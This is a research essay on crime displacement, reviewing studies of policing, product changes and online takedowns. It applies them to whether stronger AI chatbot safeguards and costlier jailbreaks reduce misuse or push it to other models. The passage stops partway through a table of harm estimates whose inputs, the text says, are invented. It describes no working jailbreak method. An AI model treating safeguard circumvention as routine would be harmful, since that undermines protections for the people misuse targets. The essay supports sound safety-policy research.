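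Some of the measures worked even though offenders had obvious alternatives. When 1,300 London post offices put screens between cashiers and customers, robberies fell from 266 in 1982 to 21 in 1985. Some robbers switched to threatening staff with a gun through the screen, but they failed more often. In Germany, motorcycle thefts began to fall after police started fining riders without helmets in 1980, because a thief who had not brought a helmet now stood out. A thief who wanted transport could have taken a car or a bicycle instead, but car thefts rose only slightly and bicycle thefts fell markedly.

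Hesseling also states that no study reported complete displacement. This is harder to accept, because the review relied on each author's own conclusion and few of them had calculated how much crime moved. During a police campaign in Washington, D.C., reported offences fell by 4,039 in the city and rose by 1,818 in the suburbs, a rise 45% as large as the fall. The researchers still concluded that no crime had moved, so Hesseling counted the study among the 22. After a crime prevention project on one public housing estate, thefts from cars there dropped from 41 to 5, while thefts in an adjacent area rose from 47 to 105. Something else may have caused part of that rise, but if the project caused all of it, the project led to more thefts than it prevented.

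Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers published a larger review of situational measures in 2009. They started with more than 200 evaluations, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, and 102 of these contained some information about displacement or diffusion. Those 102 evaluations included 574 separate checks, such as whether burglary had risen in the next neighbourhood. Displacement appeared in 26% of the checks and diffusion in 27%, so roughly half showed neither.

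These percentages are only a rough guide. Two reviewers coded each check according to whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, and a rise in nearby crime can be consistent with displacement even if it has another cause. Evaluations also contributed between five and six checks on average, and those with more checks counted for more. Displacement also varied by type, appearing in 23% of checks for movement to another place, 33% for another target and 36% for another time, although only 5% of all checks concerned time.

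Counting checks also doesn't show how much crime moved, so later reviews pooled the sizes of the effects. In 2011, Bowers and colleagues combined 16 evaluations of place-based police work, and in 2012, Braga and colleagues combined 13 evaluations of policing in crime hot spots. In both reviews, crime near the targeted areas was at least as likely to fall as to rise. The reviews share some evaluations, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears.

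Interviews with offenders suggest more displacement. Hesseling describes a study of 128 imprisoned burglars, nearly half of whom said they had never had to abandon a burglary. Of the rest, 43% said they went elsewhere when they couldn't finish one, 41% gave up at least for a while, and 16% said it depended. In a Dutch study, 72% of burglars who had failed to break into a house said they had picked another target. Only 4% said they would stop altogether if they couldn't complete a burglary. But the interviewers mostly talked to prisoners and drug addicts, who are probably more committed to crime than the average offender, so their answers are useful evidence mainly about persistent offenders.

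### How to measure displacement

A rise in crime near a protected area is hard to interpret without knowing how much crime the measure prevented and what was happening elsewhere. Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *The geographical movement of a crime*, describe a statistic that takes both into account, the weighted displacement quotient (WDQ). It uses crime counts from a treated area *A*, a buffer *B* around it, and a control area *C* that the measure should not affect. In the version the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing gives, with 0 for the period before the measure and 1 for the period after,

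WDQ = (*B*₁/*C*₁ − *B*₀/*C*₀) / (*A*₁/*C*₁ − *A*₀/*C*₀).

Suppose burglaries fall from 100 to 60 in the treated area, rise from 100 to 110 in the buffer, and stay at 1,000 in the control area. Dividing each count by the control area's 1,000 gives a numerator of 0.110 − 0.100 = 0.01 and a denominator of 0.060 − 0.100 = −0.04. The quotient is −0.25, so burglaries that moved to the buffer offset a quarter of the reduction in the treated area. The intervention still prevented 30 burglaries overall.

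A quotient of −1 would mean that the rise in the buffer cancelled the whole gain, and a lower quotient would mean that the measure increased crime overall. A positive quotient indicates diffusion. If burglaries in the buffer had fallen from 100 to 90, the quotient would have been +0.25.

The control area prevents a general rise in crime from looking like displacement. If burglaries in *C* had gone up from 1,000 to 1,100, the buffer's rise from 100 to 110 would have been the same 10% increase. The top of the fraction would be zero, and so would the quotient.

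The quotient makes sense only if crime fell in the treated area, because a measure that prevented no crime there can't have displaced any. *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention* makes this condition central to the method. Even then, a small change in the treated area can produce an extreme quotient. If burglaries there fall only from 100 to 98 while those in the buffer rise from 100 to 105, the quotient is −2.5. Both changes could easily be chance, because a count that averages 100 typically varies by about 10 in either direction. Even the 10 extra burglaries in the first example might be chance.

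In *A simple weighted displacement difference test to evaluate place based crime interventions*, the criminologist Andrew Wheeler (2018) wrote that confidence intervals showing this uncertainty cannot be calculated for the quotient. He proposed a statistic for which they can, which adds and subtracts the changes instead of dividing one by another. In the first example, it would give a net fall of 30 burglaries.

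Bowers and Johnson applied the quotient to a series of projects in the British Home Office's Reducing Burglary Initiative. They found that where burglary fell, the surrounding area was more likely to benefit than to suffer.

### Opposite results in Jersey City and Bogotá

Most evaluators look for displacement as an afterthought, but *Does crime just move around the corner?* (Weisburd, Wyckoff and colleagues, 2006) reports a study designed to detect it. The researchers chose two small parts of Jersey City, New Jersey, one with a street prostitution problem and one with a drug problem. The police cracked down in both places but not in the surrounding blocks. Observers watched the target areas and their surroundings in more than 6,000 sessions of 20 minutes each, and the researchers also interviewed offenders.

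Prostitution and drug dealing did not simply move around the corner. If anything, conditions improved in the surrounding blocks as well. Some offenders said they stayed out of other areas because different offenders controlled those areas. Even a drug dealer who moves to a corner five minutes' walk away may lose regular customers and face objections from the dealers already working there.

This careful study covered two places that the researchers had not picked at random, and it concentrated on the immediate surroundings. It shows that street markets can be hard to move a short distance, but it provides much less evidence about thieves who need no regular customers and can work on any busy street.

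Bogotá, the capital of Colombia, provided a much larger test. In the experiment reported in *Place-Based Interventions at Scale*, Blattman, Green and colleagues (2021) worked with the city to randomly assign 1,919 high-crime streets, each the stretch between two intersections, to extra police patrols, better municipal services, both or neither. According to the earlier working version (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2019, *Place-based interventions at scale*), patrol time on 756 of the streets rose from 92 to 169 minutes a day for eight months, and 201 streets were due to get services such as repaired lights and rubbish collection. The city hired no new officers. Instead, each patrol spent more time on two of the roughly 130 streets in its area.

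The researchers grouped the remaining streets by distance from the nearest treated one: up to 250 metres, 250 to 500 metres, and more than 500 metres. They could then use the most distant streets as controls, even if crime had moved to the closest ones.

The working version estimates that the extra patrols and services prevented only about 100 reported crimes on the treated streets. Its best estimate for the whole city is an increase of about 800 reported crimes, or 2%, made up of 990 more property crimes and 177 fewer violent crimes. Neither change is statistically significant, but the difference between them is. The final paper also finds displacement nearby, especially of property crime, and rules out a total fall in crime of more than 2%.

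An increase this size is very hard to notice on any one street. If crime fell by 100 on treated streets but rose by 800 overall, the other streets must have had about 900 extra crimes. Spread over the 77,848 streets outside the experiment but within 250 metres of it, that is roughly one extra crime per 86 streets over eight months. A typical study of hot spot policing, with fewer than 30 places in each group, could not detect a change that small.

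Blattman and colleagues suggest that differences in motive explain why property crime moved and violent crime did not. A thief who wants money still wants it after a police car has driven past, and he can steal a phone on the next street instead. A man who is about to start a fight may have calmed down by the time he reaches another street.

Zhong (2024), in *Unconditional Randomization Tests for Interference*, reanalysed the experiment and found the opposite pattern. Blattman and colleagues had tested for displacement by repeatedly reshuffling which streets got the patrols and counting how often the reshuffled assignments produced results as large as the real one. That test starts from the assumption that patrols had no effect anywhere, so a positive result could come from an effect on the patrolled streets themselves rather than on their neighbours. Zhong's test compares only streets without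 extra patrols in either the real or the reshuffled assignment. Zhong found displacement of violent crime, though only at the lenient 10% level, and no significant displacement of property crime.

Zhong's test can be conservative, so it may have missed some displacement of property crime. Even so, the finding that total crime did not fall much is much more certain than any claim about which type of crime moved. The explanation based on motive is plausible, but Bogotá is no longer strong evidence for it.

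Results from other cities are mixed too. In Fortaleza, Brazil, *Is Crime Displacement Inevitable?* (2025) found that each extra hour of a police crackdown in a small area reduced violent crime there by an average of 21% during the same six-hour part of the day. Crime did not rise in neighbouring areas or in later periods. A trial in Medellín, Colombia, also found no displacement, and car theft, though a property crime, fell by an estimated 11% citywide.

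Combining measures may help. In Bogotá, crime fell by 45.6% on 75 streets that received both patrols and services, according to *Micro Places*, a summary by the policing research centre CEBCP. The working version had put the fall at 57% but warned that the result depended on the method of analysis, partly because these streets happened to have more crime to begin with.

### Gas, car locks and painkillers

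Police patrols are temporary, and offenders can wait for them to leave. In three better-known cases, a change to a product permanently removed an opportunity for crime.

Until the 1960s, most British homes used coal gas, which contained poisonous carbon monoxide. Domestic gas accounted for more than 40% of suicides in England and Wales in 1963. The gas industry then gradually switched to supplies without carbon monoxide, largely for economic reasons. Ronald Clarke and Pat Mayhew reported in a 1988 paper that suicides fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, by which time deaths from domestic gas had almost disappeared. Suicide was rising in most other European countries during this period.

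Gas had caused roughly 2,300 suicides in 1963, and the annual total from all methods fell by about 2,000. If nothing else changed, only about 300 people a year switched to another method. If other causes contributed to the fall, more people switched than that, but the rise in suicides in the rest of Europe makes a large contribution less likely. Hesseling notes that the same change had a smaller effect on overall suicide rates in Scotland and the Netherlands, and that another researcher found some switching between methods.

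Suicidal crises often pass, even when the wish to die is intense, and many people who survive one do not go on to kill themselves. An obstacle that lasts longer than the crisis may therefore be enough to prevent a suicide. Criminologists took an interest because suicide seems like an act that nobody would abandon over an inconvenience.

When a measure protects only some targets, crime can move to the others, as happened with car theft in England. From January 1971, the law required steering locks on new cars but not on old ones. The proportion of new cars stolen fell to about a third of its previous level, while the risk to older cars almost doubled. According to Hesseling, the researchers who studied the change concluded that displacement to older cars had offset the benefit.

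From 1998, the European Union required new cars to have electronic immobilisers, which stop the engine from starting without a coded key. Jan van Ours and Ben Vollaard compared theft rates in the Netherlands for cars of different models and ages. They estimated that the rule halved car theft on average between 1995 and 2008, even after allowing for thieves who turned to older cars without the device. Preventing each theft cost about €1,500, far less than a car theft costs society.

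Immobilisers worked much better, even though they also left older cars unprotected. This is probably partly because their evaluation covered a much longer period. Owners scrap old cars every year, so thieves had fewer unprotected ones left to steal. Skill must have mattered too, because getting round an immobiliser took knowledge of electronics that many car thieves did not have. They could still steal the keys, but that often meant breaking into a house first.

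The last case, a change to the painkiller OxyContin, went badly. OxyContin is a slow-release opioid, and many people misused it by crushing the pills to get the whole dose at once. In August 2010 the manufacturer replaced it in the United States with a version that was much harder to crush. Abby Alpert, David Powell and Rosalie Pacula compared states where misuse had been common before the change with states where it had been rare. Misuse fell more in the first group, but heroin deaths rose much faster there, starting soon after the new pills appeared.

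A nationwide fall in heroin prices could not explain this difference between states, although a supply change that happened to affect the high-misuse states might. In their working paper, the researchers attributed as much as 80% of the threefold rise in heroin deaths since 2010 to the new pills. They found little evidence that total overdose deaths had fallen. The new pills made OxyContin harder to misuse, but people who depended on opioids still needed an opioid, and the heroin they could get on the street was of unknown strength.

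So a count of how many people switch is not enough to judge a measure. Suppose it blocks a number of acts that would each do harm *h*, and a share *m* of them turn into something else that does harm *h*′. The measure reduces total harm only if

*m* × *h*′ < *h*.

If a quarter of the people switch to an alternative, the measure backfires only if the alternative is more than four times as harmful. If nearly everyone switches, it backfires even if the alternative is only slightly more harmful.

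Displacement can also reduce harm. In one study that Hesseling cites, imprisoned robbers who had given up armed robbery had mostly moved to less violent crimes. Occasional robbers favoured fraud, and habitual ones favoured drug dealing. A count of offences might have shown little change, even though fewer people would have been threatened with a gun.

### How studies miss displacement

Evaluators usually look for displaced crime close to the protected area. This is reasonable because most offenders prefer to stay near places they know, but where evaluators draw the boundary of their search can determine whether they find displacement.

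In 1994, terrorists bombed AMIA, a Jewish community centre in Buenos Aires, and police then guarded Jewish institutions around the city. *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (2026) re-examines the effect on car theft in 876 city blocks. The guards had a strong but very local deterrent effect. The blocks are in three separate neighbourhoods that contain 6.9% of the city's population, and nobody recorded where the deterred thieves went. Blattman and colleagues accurately cite the original study of these guards as finding no evidence of displacement, but the data could not have shown displacement to the rest of the city.

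Researchers who search a wider area can miss displacement even when it is complete. Suppose a project stops 40 burglaries in one district, and all 40 take place in the rest of the city, which normally has 10,000. That is a rise of 0.4%, far too small to distinguish from ordinary variation.

Displaced crime can also make a measure look more effective than it is if the crime moves to the area researchers use for comparison. For example, if thefts fall from 100 to 60 on protected streets, but 20 of the missing 40 move to the comparison streets, thefts there rise from 100 to 120. A simple comparison would then suggest that the project prevented 60 thefts, when it prevented only 20.

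Offenders may also take longer to adapt than a study lasts. In April 1965, New York more than doubled its subway police and put officers on every train and station from 8 p.m. to 4 a.m. Robberies fell sharply at night and during the day, when there were no extra officers. The daytime benefit, which had looked like pure diffusion, wore off after about eight months. Burglars were also slow to change their methods after a project put gates across the alleys behind houses. They eventually began to enter through the front more often, though burglary still fell substantially overall.

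Some displaced crime is recorded in a different set of statistics, so looking only at the original target can overstate how much crime was prevented. In 1969, New York buses began to require exact fares, so drivers no longer carried change worth stealing, and bus robberies fell by 98%. Subway robberies, which had been growing by 46% a year, then grew by 92%. Former bus robbers probably committed some of the extra subway robberies, though not necessarily all of them.

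Shifts to another crime are especially hard to trace, because an evaluator has to guess which crime to check. A burglar may take up shoplifting, fraud or selling drugs, which leave very different records, and police may never hear about some of these crimes. When someone new replaces an arrested offender, the change is even harder to detect, because the crime figures stay the same, as they would if the arrest had no effect.

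Researchers can also wrongly blame a measure for a rise in crime that would have happened anyway. After a police campaign in St. Louis, burglary increased for a time in adjacent areas, but the evaluator suspected that new houses and shopping centres were the cause. On balance, gaps in the research are more likely to hide displacement than to exaggerate it, because most studies check a few nearby streets for one kind of crime. The evidence that crime rarely moves in full to the next street is therefore quite good, but there is much weaker evidence that it rarely moves anywhere at all or turns into something else.

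### When displacement is likely

The reasons these studies' results differ are more useful than their average for predicting displacement in a particular case. On the rational choice view, offenders are more likely to switch when a substitute offers nearly the same benefit, when they need that benefit enough to go to a lot of trouble for it, and when their existing skills transfer, so switching takes little extra effort. Where all three conditions hold, most of the blocked activity is likely to move.

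| Case | Closeness of substitute | Strength of need | Transfer of skill | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering locks on new English cars | Very close: older cars on the same streets | Varied | Complete | Displacement offset the gain |
| Immobilisers in the Netherlands | Close at first, but scarcer every year | Varied | Poor for cars with the device | Car theft about halved |
| British domestic gas | Other methods existed, but many people did not turn to them | Intense, often brief | Mostly irrelevant | Few people seem to have switched |
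| OxyContin | Close: heroin is also an opioid | Very strong and lasting | High | Many switched, and heroin deaths rose |
| Jersey City crackdowns | Poor: other offenders controlled nearby areas | Varied | Limited, since contacts belonged to the place | Nearby areas improved |
| Bogotá patrols | Close: streets within 250 metres | Lasting for thieves, often brief for violence | Complete | Some crime moved; researchers disagree on which kind |

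The middle columns are judgements made after the results were known, so the pattern looks tidier than it is. Very few researchers have used such conditions to predict displacement and then tested the prediction.

The best comparison comes from two campaigns against street prostitution in London, which used similar measures on different groups of women. In Finsbury Park, police patrols, road closures and cooperation with residents almost eliminated the trade, with very little displacement. Many of the women there had come in by train for the day and were only slightly committed to the work. The second campaign, in another part of London, moved the trade to other streets and, to some extent, other hours. The researcher, Roger Matthews, attributed the difference to the much stronger commitment of the women in the second area.

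Strong need also helps explain why people keep looking for ways around enforcement. Blattman and colleagues mention research in Mexico, where drug trafficking moved to neighbouring municipalities after crackdowns, and an experiment in India, where drunk drivers took other roads to avoid police checkpoints. The drivers may not have particularly wanted to drive drunk, but once they were drunk and in their cars, they still had to get home.

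However, addiction does not reliably predict whether someone who is blocked from one crime will commit another. Hesseling describes a study of 30 active burglars addicted to drugs. When a neighbour or a dog put them off a burglary, they were just as likely to borrow money, shoplift or sell something they owned as to find another house. Researchers in the Dutch city of Groningen interviewed 62 addicts and judged that about half were inclined to displace their crimes. The others included people who had jobs or other legal income, or who had largely given up drugs.

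Offenders also choose the easiest change available. Hesseling found that they changed the time, place or target more often than the method or type of crime. This suggests a measure should cover all the easy alternatives at once. Many projects in the review that caused no displacement covered a whole neighbourhood, city or country, so offenders had nowhere similar to go. The German rule on motorcycle helmets had this advantage, unlike the English rule on steering locks.

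These conditions also apply to AI misuse. If a chatbot refused to help a professional fraudster and a teenage harasser, the fraudster would be more likely to switch to a substitute, even if both could find equally good ones.

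## Does blocked activity move more easily online?

Distance greatly limits displacement offline, as it did among the drug dealers in Jersey City, but it matters much less on the internet. Ife and colleagues describe the internet as rooted in the real world but free of its limits of space and time. If offenders stay put mainly because moving is inconvenient, blocked crime should move much more readily on the internet than in a city.

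Moving to another online service still takes effort. People have to know that it exists, find its current address, judge whether it is a swindle and learn to use it. They may also lose money they have already paid, or a reputation they spent years building. Since about 2011, police, courts and companies have cut off many online services, and researchers have measured what the users did next. Some activity recovered within days, while some was still below its earlier level when the studies ended.

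### Attack services for hire

A booter is a website that sells denial-of-service attacks (floods of traffic), usually for $10 to $20 a month. Customers need almost no skill, and many are teenagers who want to beat an opponent in an online game.

Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Booting the Booters*, measured these attacks with decoy machines that booters mistook for ones they could use to amplify their traffic. They modelled the weekly number of attacks from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for the seasons and the upward trend, and estimated how far it fell after police action. After police took down Webstresser, then the biggest booter, in April 2018, attacks were 21% lower for three weeks. After the FBI seized 15 web addresses in December 2018, taking seven booters offline, attacks were 32% lower for ten weeks. The single takedown therefore prevented about 0.6 weeks' worth of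 attacks (21% of three weeks), and the group takedown about 3.2 weeks' worth.

Closing an advertising venue worked at least as well. In October 2016 HackForums, a large hacking forum, shut the section where booters advertised, and attacks fell by 30% for 13 weeks, a reduction equal to 3.9 weeks of attacks at the usual rate. The booters could keep running, but customers had more trouble finding and comparing them. Police had arrested the operators of a leading booter seven weeks earlier, so the closure may not explain the whole drop. Collier and colleagues also looked for unusual drops first and then matched them to events, a method that tends to favour interventions that seemed to work.

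Some customers moved to other booters, but the influx sometimes stopped the smaller ones from working properly. Others gave up over a fairly small inconvenience. In earlier research that Collier and colleagues cite, only 11% of one booter's PayPal customers switched to Bitcoin when they could no longer use PayPal.

In December 2022 police tried a much larger operation, seizing 48 booters, about half of those operating. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) studied it in *Assessing the Aftermath*, using four sets of attack records and logs of everyone who visited the seized addresses. Attacks fell by 20–40% for at most six weeks. Vu and colleagues treat this as an upper limit on the operation's effect, because attacks often fall around Christmas anyway. Twenty-five of the booters came back under new addresses, half of them within 19 hours. In May 2023 police seized 11 booters, nine of them for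 the second time. All 11 returned, and the seizures had no clear effect on attacks.

The 2022 operation closed about seven times as many booters as the one in 2018, yet its effect seems to have been shorter. One likely reason is that the FBI closed two of the three main booters in 2018, whereas two major ones that accounted for more than half of self-reported attacks survived in 2022. But these two did not grow unusually fast afterwards, and new, smaller booters made up most of the recovery, which suggests that booters are easy to replace.

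The booters that returned had 80–90% fewer visitors than before, even though total attacks recovered. So a business can lose most of its customers without any lasting fall in the crime. About 75% of the internet addresses in the logs visited only one seized booter, so many customers may have known of only one. But the logs did not cover visits to booters that the police had not seized, and one person can appear under several internet addresses.

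From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts warning people who searched for booters that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing during the campaign, while attacks on American ones kept rising. Vu and colleagues estimate that the adverts cost only a few thousand pounds. The effect wore off soon after they stopped, so an agency would have to keep paying for them.

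### Darknet markets and their best customers

Darknet markets are websites, hosted on Tor and similar networks, where people mostly buy and sell drugs. Sellers have ratings, as on eBay, and buyers pay in cryptocurrency. In November 2014 police in the United States and 16 European countries closed several of these markets in Operation Onymous.

Décary-Hétu and Giommoni (2017), in *Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets?*, followed five large markets, three of which the police had closed. They used customer reviews to estimate sales. Sales fell for nine weeks, even on the two markets the police had left open, and then rose above their earlier level. Prices hardly changed. Of the dealers who had sold only on the closed markets, 6% appeared on the two surviving markets within four weeks and 8% within twelve. These low figures may understate displacement, because the researchers could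 recognise dealers only by their usernames and could not distinguish a dealer who had changed names to avoid the police from one who had retired.

ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues (2019), in *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces*, used 133 million Bitcoin transactions to study 24 market closures between 2011 and 2019. The total value traded recovered in nine days on average, and within three days in half of the cases. Five days after a closure, the number of returning users trading on other markets had reached 85% of the number expected without the closure. About two thirds of those who moved chose the same market, usually the one with the most trade.

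The gap between 8% and 85% is much less puzzling given who was in each sample. The higher figure covers buyers, who have no reputation to rebuild, and counts only people who trade often. The closures also had different causes. Half of the 24 were exit scams, in which the administrators stole their customers' money, so customers had no particular reason to think the police were after them. But fear of the police can't be the whole explanation. According to *The recovery of online drug markets following law enforcement and other disruptions*, the number of sellers across 39 markets fell by 627 after Operation Onymous, but by 910 after Evolution, the largest market, closed in an exit scam.

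ElBahrawy and colleagues found that the people who moved were also more active, with the typical migrant trading ten times as much as the typical user who did not move. That total appears to include trade after the closure, which people who quit could not have done. A fairer comparison counts only trade on the closed market, where the median was $263 for migrants and $74 for the others, a ratio of about 3.5. If half of a market's customers quit, and each of the others traded 3.5 times as much as a quitter had, about 78% of the trade would continue.

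Dutch police provided a smaller test in December 2014, when they arrested HollandOnline, a leading seller of the drug MDMA. They kept the arrest secret for three months, so no police announcement could scare customers away. *Crime displacement in digital drug markets* (Ladegaard, 2019) compared the weekly income of established Dutch MDMA sellers on one market before and after the arrest, leaving out Christmas. HollandOnline's $11,800 a week disappeared, while the other sellers gained about $7,000 a week between them. If the arrest caused all of that gain, 59% of the lost sales moved to those rivals. The true share may be lower because trade was growing across the market after Christmas, but the comparison also leaves out any customers who went to newer sellers or to sellers in other countries.

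The trade as a whole has survived repeated closures. Ladegaard counted 19 markets before Operation Onymous and 12 after it, and the number took just over six months to recover. Sales recovered sooner because the remaining markets could take more customers. Another market, Archetyp, had more than half a million active users when European police closed it in June 2025, according to *An archetypal drug market* by the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime.

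### Communities that move together

Members of an online community lose something by moving unless the others come too. In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2021), Horta Ribeiro and colleagues followed r/The_Donald and r/Incels, two communities on the discussion site Reddit that moved to their own websites after Reddit took action against them. Both had fewer posts, active users and newcomers after the move. However, the users who moved from r/The_Donald showed more signs of hostility and radicalisation than before, so the new site may have been worse for those who stayed on it.

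Kiwi Farms, a forum known for organised harassment, survived a much broader campaign in late 2022, when several technology companies withdrew services that kept it online. Anh Vu, Alice Hutchings and Ross Anderson tracked the results in *No Easy Way Out*. Some members moved to the messaging service Telegram, and others followed the forum as it changed web addresses. After several weeks of interruptions, the forum was back on its main address with about half its previous activity and traffic. Its operator was still free to repair it, while the companies and campaigners had other priorities.

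A 50% fall is substantial for a campaign that failed to close the forum. Harassment may have fallen by less than half, though, because the members who stayed were probably the most committed.

### Payment cards

British banks introduced chip-and-PIN cards between 2003 and 2006, so a thief using a stolen card in a shop needed a four-digit code instead of a passable signature. *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson et al., 2019) describes how fraud then shifted to telephone and online purchases, where sellers asked only for details printed on the card. Banks reported losses from these purchases of roughly £150 million in 2004 and £330 million in 2008.

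Online shopping was growing quickly in those years, so this kind of fraud would have increased anyway. Still, the new cards gave criminals a good reason to prefer it, because the banks had made one way of using a card more secure but not the other, and the same stolen accounts were valuable in both.

### One piracy site, then many

The best evidence on whether the number of blocked services matters comes from film and television piracy in the United Kingdom. Courts ordered six internet providers, which together had 98% of the market, to block the Pirate Bay in 2012, another 19 sites in 2013 and another 53 in 2014. The blocks left the sites themselves online, and a determined user could visit an unblocked site, find a copy of a blocked one at a new address, or pay for a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a British computer appear to be in another country.

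Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, obtained records from a company that pays people to let it monitor their browsing. For 2014 they had data on 24,620 individuals. For the earlier blocks, the company released only averages for ten groups, sorted by how often their members had used the blocked sites. Everyone in the country faced the same blocks, so the researchers had no unaffected group and compared heavy users with light ones instead. Someone who had visited the Pirate Bay every day lost much more than someone who had visited once, so any effect of the block on behaviour should have been larger for the heavy user.

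Each time, blocking cut visits to the sites by at least 80% in nearly every group. The researchers then looked at where the users went.

After the Pirate Bay block, the site's heavier users made more visits to VPN providers and to other torrent sites, which help people copy files from one another. They did not make lasting use of legal subscription services such as Netflix. Danaher and colleagues conclude that blocking one dominant site is ineffective, and they cite a Dutch study in which a block on the same site produced no lasting fall in piracy.

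The British figures are less discouraging than this conclusion suggests, because they don't show that users replaced everything they had lost. The heaviest users' visits to the Pirate Bay fell from an average of 231 a month before the block to about 12 afterwards, while their visits to other torrent sites rose from 80 to 103. Lighter users were visiting those other sites less over the same period, so the study's estimates imply that the block added about 40 visits a month per heavy user. That is less than a fifth of the roughly 220 visits the Pirate Bay lost from each of these users. The rest may have gone to copies of the site that the researchers weren't tracking, and one visit can produce several downloads, so piracy may have fallen by much less than four fifths.

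The 2013 and 2014 blocks had clearer benefits. Users of the blocked sites made about 8% more visits to legal subscription services in 2013, and 7–12% more in 2014, than expected without the blocks. In 2014 they also visited the remaining piracy sites less. Most people had made few legal visits before, so a rise of 7–12% meant about one extra visit per person every four to six months, but around a million extra visits a month across the country.

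The fall at the unblocked sites in 2014 is harder to interpret. Visits by heavy users had already been declining slightly, and Danaher and colleagues make no claim about the size of the effect. People chosen for unusually heavy use over three months are also likely to use piracy sites less in the next three, just as a student with an exceptional mark usually does a bit worse next time. This tendency does not explain the rise in legal visits. It would also have lowered visits to other torrent sites in 2012, but those visits rose.

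### Why the number of blocked sites matters

Blocking many sites could reduce piracy by frightening people or by making it more trouble. The results from 2013 favour the second explanation. Visits fell at unblocked cyberlockers, which store pirated files, but not at unblocked torrent sites. Fear of the authorities should have reduced visits to both. Several of the blocked sites had provided convenient links to files in cyberlockers, so blocking them made those files harder to find.

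A calculation shows why this kind of trouble might increase suddenly. Suppose there are ten popular sites, and each user knows three of them, chosen at random. If a court blocks one site, everyone still knows at least two that work. If it blocks five, only about 8% of users lose all three. If it blocks nine, 70% do. Real users are more likely to know the most popular sites, so blocking those first would cut people off after fewer blocks, though friends can always recommend new sites. The first few blocks may achieve little by themselves and still be necessary for the later ones to work.

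Netflix opened in Britain in January 2012, four months before the Pirate Bay block, and legal streaming was much better established by late 2013. People may therefore have turned to legal services after the later blocks partly because better ones were available. With only three blocks to compare, the researchers cannot fully separate this effect from that of the number of sites blocked. They also followed users for only three months after each block, which is long enough to show an initial disruption but not whether users eventually found other sites they liked.

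The researchers' university programme receives gifts from the American film industry's trade association, which has an interest in the result. Danaher told TorrentFreak, in *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds*, that the programme guarantees the right to publish regardless of what the studios think. The article covers a 2024 study by Danaher and three colleagues that again found that legal viewing rose after blocking. This gives the pattern some support beyond the first three blocks, though not from an independent team.

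The Pirate Bay block is the closest precedent for an AI provider that tightens its safeguards alone. Most misusers will probably know of another chatbot, just as most pirates knew of another site. The later blocks support the earlier argument for safeguards that competitors share. But the comparison is too optimistic, because a pirate who gives up can watch the same film legally for a few pounds a month, while a fraudster has no lawful way to get what they want.

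### The cases side by side

| Case | Substitutes left | Cost of switching | What came back, and how fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| One booter closed, 2018 | Many | A new subscription and a short search | Attacks recovered after 3 weeks |
| Many booters closed, 2018 and 2022 | One of the three main booters in 2018; about half of all booters in 2022 | The same, but with a longer search | Attacks recovered after about 10 weeks in 2018 and 6 in 2022 |
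| Darknet markets closed | Nearly always two or more | A new account; sellers may lose their reputation | Trade recovered in 9 days on average, but took 9 weeks after Operation Onymous |
| Kiwi Farms disrupted | The forum's other addresses, and Telegram | Keeping track of where the others had gone | About half the activity, within weeks |
| Pirate Bay blocked, 2012 | Many familiar sites | Very little | Some visits moved within a month; no lasting rise in legal viewing |
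| 19 and then 53 piracy sites blocked | Fewer familiar sites | Finding and learning to use a new site | Legal viewing was still higher after 3 months, when the data end |
| Chip-and-PIN | Every seller that accepted card details alone | Little for a thief who already had the details | Losses from such purchases roughly doubled in 4 years |

The table compares very different quantities, and "recovered" means that activity returned to its expected level, not that the same people came back. But the number of substitutes alone still seems a poor guide to whether activity recovers. Half of all booters survived in 2022, and attacks recovered within six weeks. Kiwi Farms had its own spare addresses as a ready substitute but still lost half its activity. It seems to matter more whether people already know a good alternative and can use it without anyone else's cooperation.

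Mainstream chatbots are well known, like the larger darknet markets, and the misusers who depend on them most have the strongest reason to keep an account with a second one. Switching is easier for them than for a drug dealer, because they don't need a reputation to use a chatbot. It is also easier than leaving a forum, because a misuser who works alone doesn't need anyone else to move too. For these reasons, blocked misuse should move between chatbots at least as readily as drug buyers move between markets.

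Criminal chatbots are more like booters. Both sell cheap subscriptions to unskilled customers, and many of the sellers depend on someone else's technology. Closing one chatbot would probably help for a few weeks, while removing the adverts for all of them might help more. A booter's operator can put up another website in a day, but the supplier of the underlying technology is much harder to replace. Hughes and colleagues point out that the cybercrime underground rarely if ever invents new technology and mostly adapts what legitimate industry has made. Criminals who lose access to every leading model are therefore unlikely to build their own, and would have to wait for a company to release a comparable open-weight model.

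Misuse can also move between a single company's products, much as card fraud shifted after chip-and-PIN was introduced. If a provider strengthens the safeguards on its chatbot but leaves weaker ones on its coding tool, someone misusing the chatbot can switch to the coding tool without opening a new account.

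## Do costlier jailbreaks reduce harm or redirect it?

When a safeguard makes jailbreaks harder, some misusers give up and others switch to something else, which may work less well. Whether total harm falls depends on how many people do each and how much damage those who switch can still do. A short calculation shows how these factors combine, although nobody yet knows the right numbers for it.

### A simple model of harm avoided

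For each class of misuser,

harm avoided = *n* × *h* × *q* × (1 − *d* × *r*).

Here *n* is the number of attempts, *h* is the harm each would do, and *q* is the share that the safeguard stops. Someone who succeeds on the third try doesn't count as stopped. Of the stopped attempts, a share *d* go ahead by some other means, and each of those does *r* times as much harm as the original would have done. Making jailbreaks harder works mainly by raising *q*, because more people give up before they succeed.

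As with the change to OxyContin, a safeguard backfires only if enough people switch to something worse than the original. In this formula, that means *d* × *r* is greater than 1.

The table applies the formula to three classes of misuser. All the inputs are invented.

| Class | *n* | *h* | *q* | *d* | *r* | Harm with no safeguard | Harm stopped | Harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
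| Opportunists | 900 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 900 | 720 | 612 |
| Semi-skilled misusers | 90 | 10 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 900 | 360 | 158 |
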